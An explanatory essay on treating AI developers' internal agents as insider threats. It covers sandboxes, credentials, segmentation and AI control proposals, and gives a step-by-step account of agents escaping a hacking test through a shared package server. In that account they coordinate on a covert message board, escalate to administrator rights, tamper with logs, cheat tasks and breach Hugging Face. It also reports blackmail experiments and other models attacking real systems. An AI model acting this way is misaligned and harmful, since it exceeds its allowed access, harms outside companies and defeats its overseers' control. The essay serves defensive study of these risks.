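# Treating an AI Developer's Own Models as Insider Threats on Its Internal Network

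## How do AI models run inside the company that builds them?

The companies that train the most capable AI models also use those models for their own work. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models write code, run experiments and repair faults on the networks where their successors are being trained. Treating these models as insider threats means applying the defences that organisations developed against disloyal or careless employees and against intruders already inside a network. Those defences determine who can log in to which systems, which machines can exchange traffic, where the most valuable files are stored, and how staff detect misuse.

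Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own models inside the company, including models it never releases. Much of this use now involves agents. An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a command line or a web browser, to take many steps towards a task. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) contrasts short chatbot exchanges with the work of agents, which can run independently for minutes or hours.

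### The path of one agent session

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a repair that illustrates the access a model can have. After a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer asked Claude to investigate, giving it little more than some text for context and access to the cluster, the linked computers on which the company trains, tests and runs its models. Claude worked through the running jobs, trying one setting at a time, until it isolated the obscure debugging flag that caused the crashes, and then confirmed a fix. This took about two hours. Anthropic estimated that the same work would have taken a person two to three days.

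Details differ between companies, but the parts of such a session are much the same. A program called a harness runs on the employee's laptop or on a company server. It collects the employee's request, any relevant files and a list of available tools, and sends them as text to an inference server, a group of machines with specialised chips that hold the model weights in memory. The weights are the learned numbers that make up the model, so anyone who copies them has the model. The only thing the model does directly is take in this text and produce a text reply, which the server sends back to the harness.

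Some of the text a model produces is a tool call, a structured line that names a tool and what to do with it, such as a command to list running jobs. The harness reads the line and decides whether to carry it out. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs a generic coding agent at a frontier developer from public documents. In that reconstruction, commands on a permitted list run at once and most others need a person's approval. A person also usually reviews the agent's code before it is added to the company's codebase.

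Commands that pass the check run in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. The sandbox is often a container, which gives a program its own files but shares the core of the operating system with other containers on the same machine. A virtual machine, which imitates a whole computer, isolates programs more strictly but uses more computing resources. The harness adds the command's output to the text and sends everything to the inference server again. This loop repeats, sometimes hundreds of times. An agent may also start other agents, each with its own loop.

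An agent needs connections outside its sandbox to do useful research. It gets software packages from an internal package server and the company's code from a repository. It submits experiments to a scheduler, which starts them on other machines, and reads the results from shared storage that may also hold training data and saved copies of unfinished models. Many workloads, meaning individual running jobs such as training runs, tests or agent sessions, share these services. Each service normally requires a credential, a key or token that identifies the caller. If the session carries the employee's own credentials, the agent can reach whatever the employee can reach. Experiments the agent submits run outside its sandbox, with whatever permissions the scheduler gives them.

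Carlucci and colleagues assumed only that some agents work under such restrictions, not that the restrictions are comprehensive. They also noticed that developers publicly describe their access controls, command lists, automated code checks and sandboxes in some detail, but don't say who writes the policy that each of these enforces. How much a command list restricts an agent depends on which commands it permits, and code review examines one change at a time. Someone inside each company may well track how the permissions add up over months, but outsiders can't tell.

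### Three settings with different safeguards

The crash repair is an example of the most familiar setting, in which an agent helps an employee, though the agent can also run without an employee at the keyboard. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) covered Claude Opus 4.6, then the model the company used most. Staff had deployed it across research, model training, security and product safeguards, "in settings both with and without human operators". The main protections in this setting are permissions, logs, code review and monitoring. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes extending offline monitoring, which examines activity after the fact, to most internal use of agents built on its frontier models. The company was also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections, which implies that employees could do so.

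In reinforcement learning, the developer sets the model a task, lets it make many attempts, scores each attempt automatically, and adjusts the weights so that higher-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. For a coding agent, the task might be to fix a bug, and the score might depend on whether the program then passes its tests. Every attempt needs a sandbox with files and tools, and developers run too many attempts for people to watch. The model also changes during training, so safety test results for last week's version may not apply to today's.

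If a monitor's verdict affects a model's training score, training can reward the model for avoiding detection. Anthropic built a classifier, a program that flags suspect behaviour, for its reinforcement learning environments and had to modify it to avoid creating that incentive. The company did this work during a several-week pause in the higher-risk training of unreleased models.

The remaining setting is capability testing. Testers remove a model's safeguards to learn what it could do for someone else who had removed them. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) describes "helpful-only" variants, which lack the safety filters that developers normally apply to public products. Anthropic used one such variant of Claude Mythos Preview in a trial of how much the model helps people with virology. In tests of hacking skill, testers also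 ask the model to attack practice systems. The model then has the fewest restraints of its own while it performs the tasks that most resemble a real attack, so safety depends almost entirely on the sandbox and the network around it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) describes the hack as an attempt to steal the test's answers.

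The protections on a public chatbot therefore don't necessarily apply when the model runs inside the company. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an example from outside the tests. In May 2025, Anthropic first deployed models with classifiers meant to stop Claude from helping anyone build a biological weapon, but it left them off for the contractors' chats until April 2026.

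### Why internal use matters

A developer's staff usually have a new model weeks or months before anyone else does, according to Delaney and colleagues. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before launching it in 2023. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. In August 2026 Anthropic also disclosed an internal model, "Model 2", that it had no plans to release, The Next Web reported. Such a model gets none of the outside testing and public scrutiny that a product launch brings.

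Internal models also work close to the developer's most sensitive assets, which Delaney and colleagues list as training infrastructure, the systems that run safety tests, model weights, security controls and private code. A model with access to these could undermine safety research, tamper with the training of its successor, or copy weights out of the company. Copying weights out is especially hard to undo because the developer no longer controls the copy. An agent on a customer's network can also do damage, but it has no such access to the developer's next model.

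As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Code is an imperfect measure of how much work the models do, and Anthropic acknowledges that an eightfold rise in lines of code per engineer almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Anthropic's broader assessment in September 2026, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, covers how much AI research and development the AI itself performs, how well people oversee the agents, and how the company divides its computing power. According to 杨's report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作，3万Agent同时上岗，RSI仍未实现*, Claude "led" about 26% of the measured research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading a task means doing most of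 it on high-level instructions while a person supervises. Claude did none of the work fully autonomously. Some 30,000 agents were working in the company at the same time.

People have a lot of agent work to supervise. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) calculated in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

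OpenAI's figures use different units but support the same conclusion. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) reported 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in the company's research organisation as of mid-August. Until June, the agents' total had been below the humans'. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. In November, OpenAI published further measurements, subtitled *The jagged frontier*. The agents' success was uneven. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reported that the agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help, and failed at 75% of the complex coding tasks involved in serving models.

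Nearly all of these numbers come from the developers. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, made an outside assessment of Anthropic in October 2026 and concluded that the company was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). Readers can check the reasoning behind that estimate only to a limited extent, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The exact rates are uncertain, but the figures strongly suggest that agents are more than a marginal presence on these networks.

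### The security vocabulary

The terms for describing this risk come from ordinary corporate networks. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) supply many of the standard definitions. An insurance office with a few dozen staff is enough to illustrate them.

CISA defines an insider as any person who has, or once had, authorised access to an organisation's resources or knowledge of them. An *insider threat* is the possibility that an insider will use that access to do harm, wittingly or unwittingly. The definition covers both a claims handler who sells customers' medical records and one who emails them to the wrong address by mistake. Delaney and colleagues also apply the term only to people and treat misbehaviour by models separately, whereas the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI includes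 sabotage by models among insider threats. The wider usage suits agents well enough, since they have authorised access and can do harm with or without anything like intent.

*Least privilege* means giving each person or program only the access its task needs. NIST's catalogue of security controls applies the principle to users and to "processes acting on behalf of users", which fairly describes an agent. In the insurance office, the claims handler can open claims but not the payroll. An office manager who gives everyone a master key because separate keys are a nuisance has abandoned the principle.

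*Lateral movement* means moving from one compromised system to others on the same network. An intruder might start with the receptionist's computer, find a saved password for the file server, and then find a way into the finance director's mailbox from that server. NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* (2020) treats lateral movement as a central weakness of networks that guard only their outer edge, because little hinders an intruder who gets past it.

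*Segmentation* limits that movement. CISA describes it as dividing a network into parts that each act as a smaller network, with control over the traffic between them. Visitors to the insurance office can read their email on the guest wifi but can't reach the claims database from it. On a research cluster, segmentation would let a sandbox reach the package server but not the stored weights.

*Zero trust* is a design that checks each request for access rather than granting access based on network location. On an older office network, anyone who plugged in a laptop at a desk could open the shared drive. Under zero trust, the drive checks who is making the request, from which device and for which file, even when the request comes from inside the office.

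An AI agent working on a research cluster is already inside the company's network, because an employee gave it access. It is uncertain whether the agent will act against the people who built or instructed it, which is what researchers mean by misalignment. In February, Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 had no dangerous, consistent goals of its own and rated the risk of sabotage "very low but not negligible". By August, The Next Web reported, Anthropic had raised its rating for catastrophic harm from misalignment to "low". A model could also cause harm without a settled plan, and Anthropic's threat model includes models that pursue dangerous goals only occasionally, as well as innocent mistakes where the stakes are high.

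Many everyday checks rely on the author being honest. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer reads each proposed code change before it merges. The company's retrospective analysis found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot site, claude.ai. Those bugs were accidental, so the result doesn't show how well the reviewer would catch a flaw that another copy of Claude had inserted on purpose. It is also unclear which of the other defences (the permitted-command list, the sandbox, the credentials and the monitors) would still work if the agent itself acted against its developer.

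## How far does the comparison with a human insider hold?

Organisations have decades of practice in limiting the harm trusted people can do. Whether an AI developer can apply that practice to its agents depends on which features the agents share with employees.

### The case for the comparison

Paul Martin, a former head of the British government's protective security agency, and Sarah Mercer of the Alan Turing Institute made the comparison in *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a January 2025 commentary published by RUSI, a London defence think tank. They defined an insider as a person who betrays an organisation's trust by misusing legitimate access to things it values, and argued that the definition still works if "entity" replaces "person".

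*I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) explains that insiders can do more damage than outside attackers because they have legitimate access, understand the organisation and its security, and may have authority over others. An agent repairing a training cluster has many of the same advantages. Its credentials give it access, it learns how the company works from the code and documents it reads, and it may be able to start and direct other agents.

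Evidence that AI insiders already existed was thin in 2025. Martin and Mercer's examples included a Chinese robot that led twelve other robots away from their stations and a language model that traded on a confidential tip, then hid its reasons. They conceded that intent to deceive was not needed to explain the language models' behaviour. The same year, Anthropic compared models in its experiments to a trusted coworker who turns against the company, but knew of no such case outside the laboratory.

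*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, bases its version of the argument on official definitions. It reduces insider risk to two elements: authorised access, which can include special knowledge of an organisation, and actions that cause damage, whether or not the insider means to. The paper concerns US government agencies, but both elements apply equally well to a developer's research cluster.

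Pistillo and colleagues concluded that the risk from models is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. That is reasonable as a description of the damage, since a deleted log is lost whether a person or a model deleted it, but it goes too far as a guide to defence. For example, they want to adapt the practice of engaging early with an employee who seems to be heading towards a harmful act, and it is unclear what that would mean for a model.

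Most of the US insider-risk rules that Pistillo and colleagues examined refer to "a person" or "personnel". CISA revised its insider threat guide in September 2026. The new material warns of employees who poison training data and attackers who fool staff with deepfakes, according to Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026). SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) points out that it still does not cover the risk from AI agents themselves.

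Other bodies have accepted the comparison, at least in part. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, acknowledges that agents inside an organisation can pose insider threats. Six national cyber agencies took a similar view in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), though they were describing agents compromised by an attacker. They also cautioned that governance designed for people doesn't always work for agents, and advised organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Developers that use agents to help train and secure new models already go far beyond those limits.

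### Screening, supervision and removal

Before giving a candidate any access, an employer may check their identity, criminal record, work history and debts. Martin and Mercer found no direct equivalents for a model, but suggested some substitutes. A model card, the document that sets out a model's purpose and test results, could serve as a CV. The training data might reveal bad influences, and a public institute could keep a register of models' past misconduct.

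A developer knows much more than this about its own model, since it chose the training data and ran the tests. That knowledge hasn't made screening reliable. Anthropic acknowledged in September 2026 that its pre-release audits gave no warning of the misalignment behind four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems. The company had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. The six agencies add that AI agents may change their behaviour when they are being evaluated.

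*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) argues that no test before deployment can detect an "agentic insider threat". This follows from its definition of the term, which covers only agents that behave correctly under evaluation. Actual models may be easier to catch. When Anthropic recreated the conditions of one incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. Screening can therefore find a flaw, but it is much easier when testers know what to look for.

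Vetting people, like vetting models, can miss changes that happen afterwards. Most known human insiders turned against their employer after joining, according to Martin and Mercer. A deployed model might change for the worse because somebody edits its standing instructions or an attacker plants new ones. Reinforcement learning adds a problem that recruitment doesn't have. The model is already using tools on the company's machines while training is still changing its weights, so the company can't vet the finished model before giving it access.

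The comparison holds better for supervision. Employers use software to flag unusual activity or attempts to send data out, and the same kind of software can monitor an agent's account. Martin and Mercer also proposed having models from different vendors check one another's work, much as colleagues might notice that somebody is acting strangely. Agents can accumulate permissions as their tasks change, as employees do when they change roles and keep their old access. An agent might also persuade a manager that it can't finish its work without more access.

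The warning signs are harder to apply to a model. A security team might worry about an employee who has large debts or has just missed a promotion, but neither applies to a model. Martin and Mercer wrote that practitioners are still struggling to find valid predictors even for people.

Security Today reported that CISA recommends removing a dismissed employee's physical and remote access, recovering their equipment and barring unescorted visits. A developer can similarly revoke an agent's keys and stop its sessions, and it can also withdraw the whole model. After the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research prototype involved and restricted researchers' access to it (OpenAI, 2026). Unlike a dismissed engineer, a deactivated model can't take information to a competitor, unless someone has copied its weights.

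A model's work remains after the model is withdrawn. Claude writes most of Anthropic's new code, so if the company stopped trusting one version, it could have a great deal of code to recheck.

### Pay, loyalty and punishment

Security measures are only part of what keeps employees honest. Employees also want their salaries, usually don't want to hurt their colleagues, and know that theft could put them in prison. An agent has no salary to lose, and a court can't jail it. Martin and Mercer add that nobody has settled who should be accountable for harm that an AI system causes.

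The difference between an agent and an employee matters most for theft of data and intellectual property, according to *GDM AI Control Roadmap* (Phuong, Jenner and colleagues, 2026), a plan from Google DeepMind. Companies have relied more on deterrence than on technical barriers to stop employees from taking either. An engineer who could copy a valuable file may leave it alone for fear of the consequences. The developer can't count on that fear in an agent, so it has to block the copying or be able to catch it in time.

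The closest counterpart to an employee's loyalty is alignment training, by which a developer tries to give a model the intended goals and values. No employer can shape a recruit so directly, and alignment training would be a better safeguard than any oath or bonus if it were dependable, but it isn't yet. Anthropic searched its training for the source of the biased reasoning that Mythos 5 showed in its incident and found no single root cause.

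Deterrence may also have some effect on models. *Agentic Misalignment Deterrence* (2026) describes an experiment with a scenario from Anthropic's earlier work, in which models blackmail the person responsible for their planned deactivation. The researchers added a line to the models' standing instructions stating the probability of an audit, which they varied from zero to 95%. As the stated probability rose, harmful behaviour fell by 18 to 49 percentage points across three models. Telling the models that other people would suffer, for example through layoffs in the engineering team, made no consistent difference.

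This effect is hard to interpret. Claude Sonnet 4 improved just as much when the researchers told it that the scenario was an evaluation, whereas Opus 4 barely changed. For Sonnet 4, at least, the audit warning may have worked as a hint that this was a test. The warning is easy to add and seems worth including, but it would be unwise to remove an access control because of it.

### Security from insiders and from outsiders

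In *Comparing risk from internally-deployed AI to insider and outsider threats from humans* (June 2025), Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, contrasted how Facebook protects itself from its users with how it protects itself from its engineers. This distinction affects which defences an AI developer should choose.

Facebook's users are outsiders, and they must not be able to read a stranger's private messages by typing something into a new post. Facebook enforces this with code, without a person reviewing each post. Code can do this because users need only a narrow set of actions, and there are far too many users to supervise individually.

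Engineers can't work under such tight limits, because they change the code itself and sometimes need direct access to machines that hold user data. Companies therefore require a second engineer to approve sensitive commands and to review code before it runs near that data. Companies can supply the human labour this takes because they have far fewer engineers than users. Engineers also can't keep probing for weaknesses, because a company that catches them can fire them or call the police.

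Shlegeris thinks agents combine the hard parts of both problems. They need broad access, as engineers do, and they could outnumber the people watching them, as users do. Yet from talking to security staff at AI companies, Shlegeris got the impression that they often imagined agents mostly as outsiders, confined to small, carefully locked-down systems. Shlegeris guessed that this would fail because agents couldn't do their jobs from there, but was unsure.

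Some readers disagreed. One with a background in corporate IT thought a company could get at least 80% of the benefit of agents while giving them no more than 20% of the access. The company would keep the machines that run the model separate from the tools the agent uses, and an agent that needed more access would have to request it. Another expected companies to split agents into specialised roles, as they already separate the person who writes code from the person who reviews it. A third replied that companies would build a single agent with wide permissions because it would be cheaper and easier.

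Nobody in the exchange had measured the 80% or the 20%. Phuong and colleagues are closer to Shlegeris's view. They consider it infeasible to manage the risk only by restricting what agents can do, because agents, like employees, need deep access to be useful.

The answer probably depends on the kind of work. An agent diagnosing a fault across thousands of training jobs has to see those jobs, and a developer can't list every command it might need in advance. An agent attempting a practice exercise during training needs a sandbox and perhaps some software packages, so fixed barriers suit it well. Anthropic believes that its four incidents, which all occurred in hacking tests, wouldn't have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. Barriers are harder to design for a network where both kinds of agent use the same services, because the barriers have to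 stop agents that need almost no access while letting through agents that need a lot.

### Many copies, working fast

Phuong and colleagues estimate that fewer than 0.1% of human employees are insider threats. If the model behind a company's agents were misaligned, nearly all of those agents could be threats. This undermines any rule that requires two parties to approve an action, because such rules depend on the second party not sharing the first's motives or blind spots. One of Shlegeris's readers observed that your accountant and your electrician would find it much easier to conspire against you if they had the same brain.

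There is some evidence that copies of a model act alike. Four separate runs of Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company during one test. Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents in separate sandboxes communicated through an unauthorised channel in the Hugging Face incident. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that found the channel and refused to take part, and Anthropic saw no coordination between agents in any of its cases.

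Shared weights seem to give agents a shared tendency, which the situation can strengthen or suppress. For planning, Phuong and colleagues make the more pessimistic assumption that every agent built on an untrusted model has the same hostile goal and cooperates fully. They don't believe this of current models, which they describe as "neither strategic nor egregiously misaligned". The assumption is useful as a worst case because it exposes controls that depend on agents disagreeing with one another.

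Shared weights also make it harder to dismiss an AI agent that misbehaves. Another reader of Shlegeris's essay pointed out that a company with a hundred programmers can fire a careless one and lose about 1% of its programmers. If a hundred agents run on one model and one of them misbehaves, any remedy has to cover them all.

Procedures designed for the pace of office work are too slow for agents. CISA's guide cites research that found insider incidents took an average of 81 days to contain. Greenblatt found that OpenAI's agents took less than four hours to develop a cheat that worked throughout a hacking test. The two figures measure different things, but a company that reviews access rights every quarter could miss thousands of complete agent sessions between reviews. Agents could also spread an attack across many sessions in small steps that each look harmless to a reviewer.

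### Records, reruns and revocation

A model is in some ways much easier to monitor than a human insider. A developer can record everything an agent reads, every command it issues, and the reasoning it writes out before acting. No employer has ever had a comparable record of an employee's reasoning. Phuong and colleagues think that if the model's reasoning were guaranteed to stay as readable as it is now, developers wouldn't need some of the more advanced defences proposed in their paper.

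Even complete records can be hard to search. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of its four incidents. The company then scanned 481 million, of which 9.2 million needed a closer look by Claude. Models may also try to tamper with the records, as Greenblatt reported OpenAI's agents did with logs. A model's written reasoning may mislead investigators too. Anthropic at first accepted that its models had believed the real targets they attacked were simulated, because the models had written so, but it later regretted making such a strong claim.

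The ability to repeat an event is perhaps the greater advantage. Investigators can't rerun a human insider's actions with one fact changed, but Anthropic could restart Mythos 5 from chosen points in the incident with altered evidence. Stronger hints that the internet was real made little difference to what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another Anthropic model had stopped its attack when it realised that the target was real, but when Anthropic reran that case, the model kept attacking in most of the reruns.

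Such tests are worth a lot of effort because the results apply, at least roughly, to every agent running on the same model. By contrast, an employer who spent months examining one engineer would learn almost nothing about the other engineers.

A developer can also cut an agent off immediately, with no notice period or risk of a wrongful-dismissal claim. Revoking the agent's credentials removes only the access the developer gave it. If the agent has found someone else's password or left a program running on another machine, the developer has to find those separately.

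### Disloyalty or negligence?

"Insider threat" suggests somebody who has turned against their employer, and the incidents disclosed so far don't fit that description well. Anthropic found that its models pursued no goals beyond their assigned exercises, tried to stop the task in some cases, and didn't try to hide what they did. OpenAI identified cheating on assigned tasks as a main cause of the Hugging Face incident, although some of its agents also took on goals from one another. One of Shlegeris's readers rejected the framing, arguing that AI is a tool, the next step after scripts and macros, and has no intent.

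Unlike a macro, however, which follows steps somebody wrote, an agent chooses its own. Insider programmes have also never depended on intent. ISACA, an association of IT governance professionals, notes that most insider incidents aren't driven by malice. CISA's *Defining Insider Threats* distinguishes accidents from negligence, in which insiders generally know the rules but choose to ignore them. Anthropic described its models' conduct as "recklessness", a willingness to cause harm in the narrow pursuit of a task, which is close to CISA's idea of negligence.

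The right remedy depends on the kind of fault. *Malicious Insider Threats*, an overview for security practitioners, recommends better training or procedures to prevent honest mistakes, and better engagement with workers to prevent negligence. Anthropic's reruns suggest that models differ in a similar way. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, so clearer instructions might have prevented some of the harm. Mythos 5 responded far less to new evidence.

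Negligence still doesn't describe the models' behavior well. The careless employee in CISA's examples loses a storage device or lets a stranger follow them through a secure door. Anthropic's models worked for between 10 and 34 hours per run, and Mythos 5 registered an account under a disposable email address to publish malicious software. Their motives may have resembled a careless employee's, but they showed an attacker's persistence and used an attacker's methods, which reminders and annual training courses won't stop.

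Anthropic has since described test cases of disloyalty, in which models acted on their own motivations against a user's instructions, for example to protect another model. Proposals for AI control, including Google DeepMind's roadmap, start from the assumption that a capable internal agent may be untrustworthy and aim to limit the harm it could do, whatever its motives.

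## What happened when OpenAI's models moved through its research network?

Between May and July 2026, agents that OpenAI was training and testing used an internal software server to contact one another, reach the internet and break into Hugging Face. By 19 July, agents also had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, is the fullest account. Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, investigated part of the case at OpenAI's offices with two METR staff.

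### The test and its network

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent is given a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve secret data, called a flag. As is common in capability testing, OpenAI ran the test without the classifiers that block dangerous hacking in its products. It launched tens of thousands of agents starting on 7 July, and some had large enough budgets to run for days.

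Two models took part in the attack. One, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already available to customers but ran here with reduced safeguards. The other was a research model of similar size that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, and never meant to release. Greenblatt estimates that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the research model. That share depends partly on how many agents of each model were running, so it doesn't show that Sol was less likely to attack.

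Each agent worked in its own sandbox with no direct internet access, but it could install software packages from Artifactory, a commercial package server that OpenAI ran on its own network. If Artifactory didn't have a package, it fetched a copy from the internet.

The server had internet access that the agents lacked, so the arrangement was safe only if the server fetched nothing but packages. It also depended on agents in separate runs having no contact with one another, although they shared the server and, in many cases, a credential.

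### A message board on the package server

The trouble began in training, with broken tasks. On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which it couldn't open because it had no internet access. OpenAI hadn't meant the task to be impossible. The agent kept looking for a way to finish and tried to get the package server to fetch the files. It failed, but left a file of its own on the server.

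Four days later, an agent in another training run needed a protein database it couldn't reach. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have the file, and left a note on the server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" From 13 May, other agents found notes like this and added their own.

The agents could do this without breaking into anything, because the shared credential OpenAI had given them for installing packages also let them leave files that other agents could read. Sharing one credential among many workloads also makes it harder to work out afterwards which workload did what.

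By 26 May, agents were reaching the internet through the server, partly by using information from the message board. An agent that could control the server's requests effectively had the server's internet access as well as its own permissions.

Around the same time, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and also saw some instances of forbidden internet access. This was more than six weeks before the breach of Hugging Face. OpenAI did not explain in its report what the team did with this information, and training continued through June.

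On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run obtained administrator rights over the package server. A previously unknown flaw let them turn a credential meant only for installing packages into an administrator credential. They then created their own accounts, which didn't depend on the original credential.

### The alerts of 27 June and 5 July

The next day, a monitoring tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and recognised that agents were using the package server as a message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff still advised that the run didn't have to stop. OpenAI did not explain why. Scanning may have seemed normal in a test that asks agents to hack things. If so, monitoring any test of this kind would have the same problem.

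The agents overloaded the server, which failed late on 4 July. On 5 July, responders found an unauthorised account and unauthorised programs on the server, took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. On 5 and 6 July, they removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the known route to administrator rights and limited the requests agents could make. They also rebuilt the server, which happened to erase the message board. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

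OpenAI says the message board's existence and significance "were not apparent" to the leaders responsible for this response. Yet an internal team had seen agents using it in late May, and on-call staff had identified it eight days earlier. Without that knowledge, the leaders had reason to treat the case as one compromised server. The repairs closed the routes agents had used, but separate runs still shared a server that could reach the internet.

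This was probably the best chance to prevent the breach, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from runs launched after the restart. In its post accompanying the report, OpenAI accepted that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response".

The repairs failed soon after testing resumed. The earliest new run that Greenblatt examined began at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July. A few minutes after midnight, agents reached an outside website through the rebuilt server, and by the following afternoon they had a new message board. Removing the shared credential had not separated the runs, because agents could still leave messages using the minimal access they needed to install packages.

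### The breach of Hugging Face

Roughly 1,200 agents used the main new board. They were a small fraction of those OpenAI had launched, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. One agent, stuck on an impossible task, gave its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. The newcomer later directed work by hundreds of others. Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chances of passing but might produce useful information for the group.

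OpenAI had given each agent its own task and score, so an agent had no obvious reason to sacrifice its result for another's. Many did so anyway once they could communicate, which is a problem for controls that rely on insiders having separate interests.

On 9 July, two agents independently gained control of the virtual machines around their sandboxes. When one tried to connect to the internet, OpenAI's network controls blocked it, as intended. The agent then went through the package server, which the controls still allowed to connect to the internet.

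Agents also took over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing company. The application accepted requests without a login and gave the agents a base outside OpenAI. On 10 July, an agent found credentials for 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. Any agent that read the post could act as those users.

Hugging Face's servers automatically process the datasets that users upload, and they treated this data as trusted. Starting on 11 July, agents exploited this, first to read private information and then to run their own code on 41 production servers. Credentials stored on those servers gave access to other systems, including the company's private network, code repositories and messaging system. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code on a single server to having administrative access across several clusters.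 Zero trust is meant to limit this kind of lateral movement. The agents also downloaded four private code repositories and some internal data.

Greenblatt counted about 700 agents in the attack. More than 90% of the agents already established on the message board when it began joined in. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One agent was about to run code on Hugging Face's systems when it stopped, reasoning that it shouldn't do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm". Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission and went ahead. The second agent had no more authority than the first, which either had no way to check this or didn't try.

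At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large number of agents stopped at once, including the most important coordinators. The investigators didn't know why. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July, before anyone at OpenAI had connected the company's tests with the attack.

### What Hugging Face saw

Hugging Face did not know who was behind the intrusion when it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. The company had detected the intrusion with a system that uses a language model to separate real security signals from daily noise. It could tell that the attacker was an autonomous agent system, but not which model was involved. It found no evidence that anyone had tampered with its public models or datasets, and it reported the case to law enforcement.

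The speed and volume of the activity made it hard to investigate by hand. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* (2026), an interactive replay, reconstructs 17,613 logged actions between 9 and 13 July, peaking on the third day. Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse the log, and estimated that this took hours instead of the usual days.

Commercial models at first refused to analyze the log because it was full of real attack commands. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own machines. Greenblatt's team had a similar problem examining OpenAI's transcripts until OpenAI gave the team access to GPT-5.6 Sol without the hacking classifiers. A developer that plans to use AI to investigate its agents should therefore arrange access in advance to a model that will process attack data.

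Hugging Face's records also show that OpenAI knew little about its own agents. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response, and its investigation had found the name of OpenAI's package server. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, pointed to this exchange as how OpenAI learned that it was responsible.

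OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, "strongly" believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It was then unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint to law enforcement.

### Administrator access on 19 July

Agents were also attacking OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI considers this activity separate from the events that led to the Hugging Face breach, but both involved the package server. Starting on 9 July, an agent tried to replace a trusted piece of test software on the server with its own version, and it eventually succeeded. Any machine that later requested the original could have received the replacement, but OpenAI found no evidence that any did.

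On 13 July, agents stole the key that the package server used to sign administrator credentials. Six days later, in a separate test run, agents running on a different unreleased model found the key on the server, along with code for using it, in an area that anyone on the network could read without logging in. They could then create administrator credentials without repeating the original break-in.

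A later run inherited the access that the first run had gained, which is a less obvious way for separate runs to communicate. Ending the first run therefore had not ended that access. A company that replaced a suspect model could have the same problem unless it also removed everything the old model had left behind.

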